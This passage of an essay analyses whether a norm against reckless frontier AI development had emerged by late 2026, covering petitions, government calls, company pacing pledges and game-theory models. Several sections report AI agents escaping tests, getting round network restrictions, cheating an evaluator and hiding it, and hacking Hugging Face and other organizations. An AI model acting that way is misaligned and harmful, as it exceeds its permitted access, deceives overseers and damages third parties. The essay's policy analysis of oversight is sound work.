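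The statement attracted an unusually mixed group of signers, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former aide Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders and Prince Harry. The Future of Life Institute had listed 134,015 signatures by June 2026. By Simmons and Jo's reasoning, such a group should be hard to turn against the norm all at once, because its members have little else in common. But the variety is mainly political, since most of the people the institute named at the launch were American or European.

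The institute also commissioned opinion polls. In the one it released with the statement, 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the existing lack of regulation. A later poll, which accompanied *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, found 69% in favour of a prohibition on similar terms and 9% against. The questions were worded differently, so the two figures don't show that support grew. Campaigners chose the questions, and people tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement when agreeing has no consequences for them. Still, the 60-point gap between support and opposition in the later poll is hard to explain by wording alone.

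The coalition behind *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* met in New Orleans in January 2026 and published its principles in March. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) describes an alliance of conservatives, progressives, trade unions and faith groups. Signers include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America. The coalition adopted the superintelligence prohibition almost word for word and put it beside demands about children, jobs and privacy. It also grafted a demand onto the accepted practice of drug testing, with a principle that would require companies to test chatbots for harm to users' mental health before release, "like drugs". Parents who have never thought about superintelligence may care a great deal about chatbots that talk to children. The risk is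 that politicians satisfy the coalition with a child safety law and leave frontier AI unregulated.

The red lines campaign focused on the United Nations. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, and The Future Society, a policy group, launched it during the General Assembly with help from a research centre at Berkeley. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organizations have signed. Unlike the institute's best-known supporters, the signers include well-placed people in China, such as the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the policy scholar Xue Lan. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Chinese AI company Z.ai also signed, as did Ahmet Üzümcü, who used to run the organization that enforces the ban on chemical weapons.

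The organizers also present some of their examples as rules that governments have already accepted. They point out that the United States and China have agreed to keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, and that all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, have rejected AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. But these precedents concern how people use AI, so they offer much less support for a limit on how capable a company may make it.

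Other activists have brought AI into older causes or called for stronger measures. *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin, 2026) describes the Rome assembly, where laureates, scientists and religious leaders with a background in nuclear disarmament urged governments to halt the nuclear and AI arms races together. In the *Time* article *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) argued against waiting for "another warning shot".

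### Employees and chief executives

Some of the most prominent people calling for restraint in AI run the companies that would have to accept it, whereas no mine manufacturers led the campaign against land mines. Those who signed *Pacing the Frontier* include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division.

Their comments explain why people who fear a race keep taking part in it. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed to help establish "common knowledge" that companies might need a way to coordinate. The statement could work like the poll in Andreoni and colleagues' experiment, but the employees face a harder problem than the players did, because an AI company may gain by speeding up when its rivals slow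 down.

Amodei went further in September 2026 in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. White, in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, quotes its central demand: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Amodei thought even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability would give researchers time to make them safer. Recursive self-improvement helped persuade him, as did an incident that summer in which AI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during an OpenAI test.

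Under his plan, companies would give outside evaluators a permanent place inside their organizations, work together more closely on safety, and agree on common standards across democratic countries. International agreements covering other countries would come later.

Rivals quickly approved. White reports support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who called the direction correct but thought parts of the plan needed another look. Altman promised to give independent evaluators the same access that employees have. That commitment is specific, but it concerns the part of the plan that slows a company least. Endorsing a slower pace is much easier than agreeing with competitors on how much to slow down and for how long.

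### What governments have signed

The Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, took up the issue after an Anthropic researcher gave a public warning. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) reports his argument that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of what they made. The comparison presents AI as a weapon that its makers can't control, and government intervention as normal.

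Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September 2026. Leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries signed it at the launch, along with the president of the European Commission. Some accounts say 22 countries, but that is the number of signatures, two of which were Finnish. Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed, and the rest were mostly European. By 2 November about 30 countries had signed, according to Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026).

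The day after the launch, Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that several of the biggest AI powers were missing, including the United States, China, Britain, Japan and India. British prime minister Andy Burnham said he hoped to broker a global agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency. In November, Britain promised in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) to work with Norway on AI security and international governance.

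Signing the Call commits a government to very little, and none of the signers promised to pass a law or set a date. They ask companies to carry out testing, governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI reaches certain levels of capability. The Future of Life Institute wanted more, and Brakel (2026) responded in *We must pressure AI companies* by calling for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement.

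The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 brought together six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands) and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). All the governments except France had been among the first to sign the Norwegian-Finnish Call, so the Paris Call brought in mainly companies.

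The Paris signers undertook to:

- establish a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks, including the risk of losing control of them
- publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format
- comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognize, with independent evaluation

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the companies also promised shutdown mechanisms, but that CeSIA thought the document was too weak. The document has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and Google and Meta did not sign it. The promise to comply with standards depends on whether national authorities have any.

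The United States has preferred its own arrangements. At the UN General Assembly in September, Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI (Aguirre, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, 2026). A week later, on 29 September, he and several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name is misleading because, as *What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, November 2026) explains, the administration now uses "Super Intelligence" for AI of every kind. The commitments are voluntary, but they now have deadlines. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. The Accord includes two large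 developers that stayed out of the Paris Call, but it creates no obligations between states.

The United States has also talked directly to China. After a summit in September, it announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. In *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Catherine Thorbecke writes that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while according to China's account the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) found no such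 agreement in any written statement. Neither government has promised to test models before release or to slow their development.

On 23 November, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026). Only member states can agree to such a framework. Guterres had already called for the "responsible pacing" of AI in his farewell address to world leaders, which was closer to the employees' demand than anything governments had signed.

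### The case against restraint

Many opponents argue that a country that slows down will lose to one that doesn't. US Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety". Even people who think AI is dangerous can make this argument, because if American companies slow down and Chinese companies don't, the dangerous systems will still arrive, only later and under a government that Americans trust less. China's foreign ministry gave the argument some support in September 2026, when, White reports, its spokesman Guo Jiakun called Amodei's proposal "fearmongering" and indicated that China had no plans to slow its own development.

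This is a powerful objection to slowing down alone, and the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* accept it. It is a weaker objection to outside testing, which a company can undergo without losing its lead. It also depends on the winner of the race being able to control what it has built. If the winner can't, who wins matters much less. China may also have its own reasons for caution. Chen Yixin, who heads its Ministry of State Security, has warned that AI could threaten the Communist Party, though he was talking about cyber attacks and information, not superintelligence.

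Some American politicians object specifically to international rules. In its AI Action Plan, quoted in Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI*, the Trump administration complained that many international efforts had promoted "burdensome regulations" or come under the influence of Chinese companies. Senator Ted Cruz wanted Congress to "counter excessive foreign regulation". Their concern is partly about sovereignty, since an international body that could stop an American company from releasing a model would have power that Congress had not given to any American agency.

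Restraint could also delay benefits. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, supports independent evaluators but says companies "also need to accelerate and spread the benefits of AI". If restraint delays the discovery of a drug by a year, some patients will die as a result, though nobody will know which deaths the delay caused. Governments that want oversight also take this concern seriously. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) describes responsible AI as an unprecedented source of economic, scientific and social progress.

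The Future of Life Institute replies that people can get those benefits without superintelligence, from controllable tools built for particular problems. That answers the objection only if the benefits can be separated from superintelligence. A general-purpose model that is better at designing drugs may also be better at AI research, so a limit on one ability could hold back the other.

In August 2025, backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favoured strict AI regulation. Campaigners for restraint therefore face the kind of organized opponent that Bob thought scholars of norms had neglected.

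Another worry is that restraint would leave very few organizations in control of AI. Nadella said of AI that "this cannot be controlled by a handful of entities". In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that limiting who may build powerful AI would concentrate power in a few companies and make society more vulnerable if one of them failed. Testing rules may also concentrate power, though to a lesser degree, because large companies can afford evaluators more easily than new ones. Lawmakers can reduce this effect by placing the heaviest duties on large developers, as California's 2025 law on frontier AI does for those with annual revenue above $500 million.

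Many campaigners for restraint also worry about concentrated power, but they see it as a reason for restraint. The Pro-Human coalition opposes AI monopolies and thinks the AI race creates them. Governments outside the leading AI powers have a similar concern about inequality between countries. The Norwegian-Finnish Call asks for stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries" in access to AI's benefits. This wording may have made it easier for Kenya and South Africa to sign.

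Other critics doubt the danger. The Decoder reports that some people in the field consider the warnings exaggerated or even strategic. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award in computing with Hinton and Bengio, has long thought that fears of human extinction are overblown. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organizations adopt new technology slowly. They would rather make society more resilient to accidents and misuse than restrict AI on the assumption that superintelligence is coming.

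Events in 2026 weakened part of this case. The hack of Hugging Face showed that AI agents could leave a test and break into a real company. The Future of Life Institute cites a report by the evaluator METR with evidence that AI had nearly doubled the pace of development at Anthropic. Slow adoption by other businesses does little to restrain a company that uses AI to improve AI. But faster progress and a serious hack do not establish that humans will permanently lose control. A sceptic can accept both and still prefer better security to slower frontier development.

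### Distrust of companies that propose their own rules

Støre thought a warning from the makers of a dangerous product was a reason to act, but others are suspicious of such warnings. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" as part of a strategy to capture its regulators. A year later Guo Jiakun used nearly the same word about American companies. On this view, a leading company exaggerates the danger to obtain rules that its smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

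The campaigners who condemned Anthropic in November 2026 made almost the opposite accusation, since they believe its warnings but doubt its conduct. Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, said that Anthropic warned in public of uncontrollable systems while telling investors that recursive self-improvement was its "competitive advantage". The institute also complains that the company dropped a promise to pause unsafe development and refused to support a Californian safety bill until legislators removed important provisions. The signers included the psychologist Steven Pinker and co-founders of the AI companies xAI and Hugging Face. White adds that Anthropic had decided not to submit one of its latest models to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing.

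Neither accusation shows that restraint is a bad idea, since advocates who profit from a warning or act hypocritically can still be right. But the distrust affects who should write and enforce the rules. It strengthens the case for relying on evaluators who choose their own tests and publish their findings, rather than letting companies decide when they must stop.

A more charitable explanation of Anthropic's conduct is that it sincerely wants everyone to slow down but refuses to go first, because its rivals would overtake it and it would lose its influence over them. From outside, this looks much like insincerity. Accepting a real disadvantage would help to distinguish the two, and on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks.

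Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's president, asked Anthropic to immediately stop pursuing recursive self-improvement and to push for a law requiring its competitors to stop too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also called for common rules and has written that companies should pursue recursive self-improvement "very carefully, if at all". They disagree mainly about whether Anthropic should stop before anyone else has to.

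## What stage a norm against reckless AI development has reached, and what a cascade would take

By December 2026, no norm obliged every frontier company to slow down, which is largely why there was a dispute over whether Anthropic should stop first. But some of the four proposals had got much further than others, so each needs a separate assessment.

| Proposed norm | Stage in December 2026 | Best sign of progress | Main weakness |
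|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Late emergence | Very different governments have adopted some form of it | Few rules insist on outside testers |
| An ability to slow the frontier deliberately | Emergence | Leading companies have delayed training | No agreed meaning |
| Red lines | Emergence | Hundreds of prominent supporters, including some in China | Campaigners have not settled where the lines are |
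| No superintelligence until it is safe and the public accepts it | Early emergence | Strong support in American polls | Neither the United States nor China has accepted it |

### How far testing has come

*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, calls testing before release the strongest point of agreement among governments. In June 2026 Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which companies give the government up to 30 days' access to a frontier model before releasing it. In China, the Shanghai AI Lab requires tests for extreme risks before release, and Chinese standards also favor such tests. The Emirati company G42 examines models more closely as they pass set capability levels. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on the most capable general-purpose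 models.

These adopters have little in common politically, which might mean that a cascade is starting, or they may have noticed the same dangers at about the same time and learned from events rather than followed one another. They also mean different things by testing. A Chinese laboratory that tests its own model and an American company that gives the government access to one have both met a demand for testing, but only the American company has let an outsider examine its model. The AI Act also allows internal testing. The idea that somebody should test a frontier model before release is close to a cascade, while the Norwegian-Finnish demand for independent evaluation is still emerging.

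Experts also disagree about what an adequate test is. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on the best way to model AI risks. Rules in Europe and California call for risk assessments but mostly leave the method open. Europe's code of practice, for example, calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them. Engineers can specify most of the ways a nuclear reactor might fail, but nobody can do that for a general-purpose model. A company could therefore run a weak test and plausibly say it had complied.

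### Sixty-five states, or two

A third of the UN's 193 members is 65 states. The Norwegian-Finnish Call had about 30 signatories by early November 2026, less than half that number. Other AI declarations have drawn more support. Floridi's *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect* notes that 88 countries and international organizations adopted the New Delhi Declaration in early 2026. But that declaration is non-binding and mainly concerns inclusive AI development, so its adoption is weak evidence of support for restraint.

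Support has not grown steadily either. At a British summit in November 2023, twenty-eight countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which raised concerns about catastrophic risks. By the summer of 2025, many of the same governments had changed their tone. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, found that the word "safety" did not appear in that year's G7 statement on AI. NATO had published a plan to "win the technology adoption race" that accepted some risk in order to move faster. A norm past its tipping point should have better survived a change of American president. The renewed interest in 2026 followed a series of alarming incidents, and it may fade if the incidents stop.

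The number of signatories would be a poor guide to the norm's progress. Most have no company at the frontier, so they give up little by signing, like the many states without nuclear weapons that ratified the test ban treaty. Frontier development is concentrated in a few American and Chinese companies. This makes the United States and China critical states in Finnemore and Sikkink's first sense, because the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai reached the same conclusion about an international slowdown.

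Some other governments have leverage. The Netherlands, which signed both the Norwegian-Finnish Call and the Paris Call, is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. The European Union can keep a model out of its very large market. Neither can stop an American or Chinese company from training a model for its own use.

### How companies explained themselves

The companies' conduct is better evidence than signatures. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents in OpenAI's internal tests got round network restrictions between May and July 2026. The agents cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three cases, later four, in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations'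 systems.

OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August, and Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). In September OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after one of them evaded safeguards to reach the internet (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend (Reuters, September 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

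Neither company claimed that its agents had a right to break into other people's systems. Anthropic said its model had shown "motivated reasoning", because it kept assuming it was in a simulation after seeing evidence that it was not. Both companies pointed to flaws in their training methods, installed new monitoring, and asked the evaluator METR to review what had happened. Excuses like these are a sign of a norm by Finnemore and Sikkink's test. But hacking was already a crime, and nearly everyone disapproved of it. The excuses therefore suggest that the companies respect the old norm against hacking, and are only weak evidence of a new norm against reckless development.

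Governments reacted in much the same way. The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report of 4 December. Both companies had disclosed that their agents escaped from tests and hacked other systems. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026) adds that some lawyers think the law doesn't cover such tests because of an exemption for research. The Commission is concerned with how the companies contain and test their models rather than how fast they improve them.

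The companies' reasons for carrying on are better evidence of a new norm. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei calling a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, but said Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, argues that empowering people is a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. These executives evidently expect criticism for continuing, as the American government did when it explained its mines in Korea.

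### Competition, liability and publicity

Companies might say and do all this even if no norm existed. Nolan describes Anthropic and OpenAI as competing to look more attentive to safety, while trying not to slow down so much that they lose customers. Both were then preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic did so on 19 November, raising a record $81 billion, and announced its six-week training delay eleven days later. Publicity is a plausible motive, but it doesn't rule out a norm, because a reputation for caution helps a company only if customers, officials or employees think a responsible AI company ought to be cautious.

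Fear of lawsuits and fines would explain the new monitoring and the tighter limits on internet access. It explains the November delay less well, since Amodei said no incident had prompted it. But a company expecting an investigation has reason to look careful in advance.

Competition could explain it too. A company near the front can tolerate a short delay, and shared limits would make it harder for rivals to overtake it. The Fudan centre thinks Anthropic uses its safety message to strengthen its market position. In June, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing AI. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think the call was genuine (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*).

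A large sacrifice would help to separate these motives, but the November delay was probably not one. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*), and the company moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to projects such as alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). But forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but wants a pause as soon as possible.

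OpenAI's decision to shelve a model is also ambiguous. The Wall Street Journal reported that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its assigned tasks, and few customers would want such a model. The evidence for a norm would be much stronger if a company kept to a limit while a rival overtook it. So far the companies explain their decisions as if people expect restraint from them, but none has had to show that it will accept a serious loss to meet that expectation.

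### What a cascade would need

A norm of "pacing" needs a clear definition, because a company can't violate it until people agree on what it means. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what it means. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines it as moderating when AI above a specified level of capability is developed in a given jurisdiction, but someone still has to specify the level. South Korea and China already use about 10²⁶ computing operations in training as a reference point for advanced models. That figure helps identify which models a rule covers, but not what their makers must refrain from doing.

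OpenAI has proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise over time, with proof of adequate safeguards required before each further step. Downes (2026), in the short commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses this as a fancy way of having no limits. In Bloomfield's terms, OpenAI looks like a competitor entrepreneur because it offers a different norm from the prohibition campaigners want.

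One possible measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text; a lower score means better prediction. Developers would agree not to go below a certain score until they could monitor AI well enough. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) like having a concrete number but think companies could get round it. A company could, for example, train a very capable model that never used the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text poorly, so its score would make it look weaker than it was.

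The United States and China have talked about AI risks, but neither has promised to slow development. Lifland and colleagues suggest that the United States could begin alone. Chinese companies learn from American models and may steal American methods, so slower American progress would slow them too. A norm might start this way without China's agreement, but acting alone probably would not be enough in the long run. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, much longer than the American lead over China.

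**A body that monitors** partly exists. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR employees now have much the same access as its own staff, and that it can't veto their reports. OpenAI announced similar agreements with four organizations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), though it can ask them to delay publication. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that at most laboratories outsiders can ask, warn or publish, but can't stop anything. The European Commission has more power, but only over the European market. No inspectors cover both American and Chinese companies.

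**Loss of standing.** Critics do shame AI companies, though often for inconsistency. When Altman called for limits, Landymore (2026) joked in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that it was a pity nobody could do something about it. Such mockery holds a company to its own words, but a rival that never calls for restraint escapes it. Investors don't seem to have punished recklessness. Anthropic raised its record sum months after disclosing that its models had broken into real organizations.

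Methods for verifying compliance are still mainly proposals. Larsen and Dean (2026) suggest in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and that an independent auditor check their figures. Regulators could then cap the share that goes to making models more capable. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year, but they doubt that would be enough.

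Verification between hostile states is possible. Rosenbacke and colleagues recall that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to let each other's inspectors onto missile sites. AI development is harder to verify than missiles, which inspectors can count, because the same data centre can serve customers one day and train a more dangerous model the next.

### When self-interest favours slowing down

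Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argues that such problems make restraint harder for AI than it was for nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. In his account, each developer does better by racing, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if all held back. Whether racing is a developer's best choice depends on how bad a disaster would be, and two papers from 2026 use game theory to work out when it is.

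*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose once whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. If the winner keeps control of its AI, winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, both states suffer harm of size *C*. A winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control, a figure based on surveys of AI experts.

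A state will pause alongside a pausing rival if

*C* ≥ (*W* / 0.15)(1 − e^(−*B*))(1 − *P*) − 1

and will pause even against a racing rival if

*C* ≥ (0.85*W* / 0.15)(e^*B* − 1)(1 − *P*) − 1

Here *P* is the state's chance of winning if both make the same choice, and *B* measures the advantage of racing against a rival that pauses. For two evenly matched states, with *B* at 1.5 as in one of the paper's scenarios, the formulas give these results:

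| Winner's advantage (*W*) | Cost at which a state pauses if its rival does | Cost at which it pauses whatever its rival does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the loser gets nothing) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Suppose the loser of an AI race gets nothing, and both governments think losing control of the AI would be five times as bad as a safe win would be good. Each will pause if it trusts the other to pause, and race if it doesn't. If one state is well ahead, the leader may prefer to pause while the other races to catch up.

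The model may make pausing look better than it is. In it, a state that pauses can still win the race and then faces no risk of losing control, which is closer to perfectly careful development than to a moratorium. Governments also act on the danger they perceive. Roussel and colleagues argue that this perception is growing and cite the creation of the American and British safety institutes, but both governments have since dropped "safety" from the institutes' names. Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, who co-wrote the paper, work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

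Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two firms that care only about profit and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate *g*, measured as a share of the firms' top speed. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits permanently. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. The outcome depends on the effective risk of disaster per unit of time when both firms race:

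- If the risk is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain permanent restraint.
- If it is between that figure and (1 − *g*)α, both racing and restraint are stable.
- If it is above (1 − *g*)α, restraint is stable but constant racing is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and safety research at half the top speed, the cut-offs are 0.5 and 1. If safety research moves at 90% of the top speed, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain because a firm that limits itself to that speed gives up less growth.

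In the middle range, each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. In one of the paper's examples, a leader whose rival will never slow down earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit flow by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing. If the rival will slow down too, the leader earns more by slowing down. Secrecy makes mutual restraint harder, because a firm that can hide its newest models has longer to build a lead before its rival responds.

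Fudenberg and Koh assume that there are only two firms and that neither can change the rate of safety progress. They also leave out any concern for the rest of society, which would make restraint easier if the firms had it. The disaster in their model is far worse than anything that has happened. The break-ins of 2026 did not end anyone's profits, so a firm that judges the danger by them may conclude that it should keep racing.

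Both papers suggest that a norm would matter most when companies and governments think the danger is moderate. They would then be willing to slow down if they expected others to, and a public standard with inspectors could create that expectation. If they think the danger is small, expecting others to slow down won't be enough, and governments would have to make racing less profitable.

### Prestige, empty declarations and bad habits

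Norms often spread because governments imitate the countries they admire, and leading in AI currently brings admiration. France shows how this can work against restraint. In 2022 it proposed that the European Union's AI Act cover general-purpose models. In June 2023 the French company Mistral raised €105 million, and later that year France joined Germany and Italy in arguing for self-regulation. In a joint paper, the three governments said that Europeans needed to make their mark in "the global race of AI". Kraus thinks lobbying and the fear of missing out both played a part. Prestige is a serious obstacle to slowing down, but less of an obstacle to testing, since a country can test its models and still lead the field.

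Floridi worries that declarations are replacing action, a problem he calls "normative inflation." As governments issue more statements without enforcing them, each new one carries less weight. The public may also think it is protected when it isn't, and stop demanding real rules. Some earlier declarations did lead to law, including principles that contributed to the AI Act. Floridi therefore suggests checking whether a text has a review date, prepares for a binding agreement by a deadline, assigns duties to specific actors, and requires monitoring or reporting.

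The Norwegian-Finnish Call does poorly on these tests because it sets no dates and its signatories promise little themselves. The Paris Call does somewhat better because the companies undertook to publish evaluation results. The White House Accord is voluntary and American, but it is firmer than either on duties and deadlines because six named companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by a set date. None of the three leads to a binding treaty on a fixed timetable.

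An industry can also become used to unsafe practice. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance after studying the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers had seen damage to the seals on the shuttle's boosters on earlier flights, but each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, see four of the same causes in AI companies:

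- pressure to deliver
- false confidence from past success
- warnings that do not reach the people in charge
- weak outside oversight

The events at OpenAI over the summer fit the third cause quite well. Its engineers noticed unauthorized traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until July. But both companies paused training afterwards, so they had not yet come to regard such behaviour as normal. Barkett and colleagues chose three famous disasters as their cases and acknowledge that these can't show how often this kind of drift ends badly. If break-ins become routine and the pauses get shorter, their argument will look much stronger.

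### Whether a norm could spread in time

Finnemore and Sikkink estimate that the norm of women's suffrage took more than eighty years to reach its tipping point. Amodei notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models took four years to go from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. A norm against reckless AI development that developed as slowly as women's suffrage would come too late to be useful.

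The mine ban shows that norms can develop much faster, since governments signed the treaty only five years after the campaign began. But the campaigners could do a great deal of good without the United States, Russia and China, because each country that gave up mines made some people safer. Supporters of slower AI development lack that advantage, because an agreement to slow down among thirty countries without frontier companies would not slow frontier development.

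Outside testing could follow the mine ban's route more easily. Governments with large markets could agree on a common test and keep out models that had not passed it, whether or not the United States or China joined. Companies would then have a commercial reason to comply, though not for models they use only internally.
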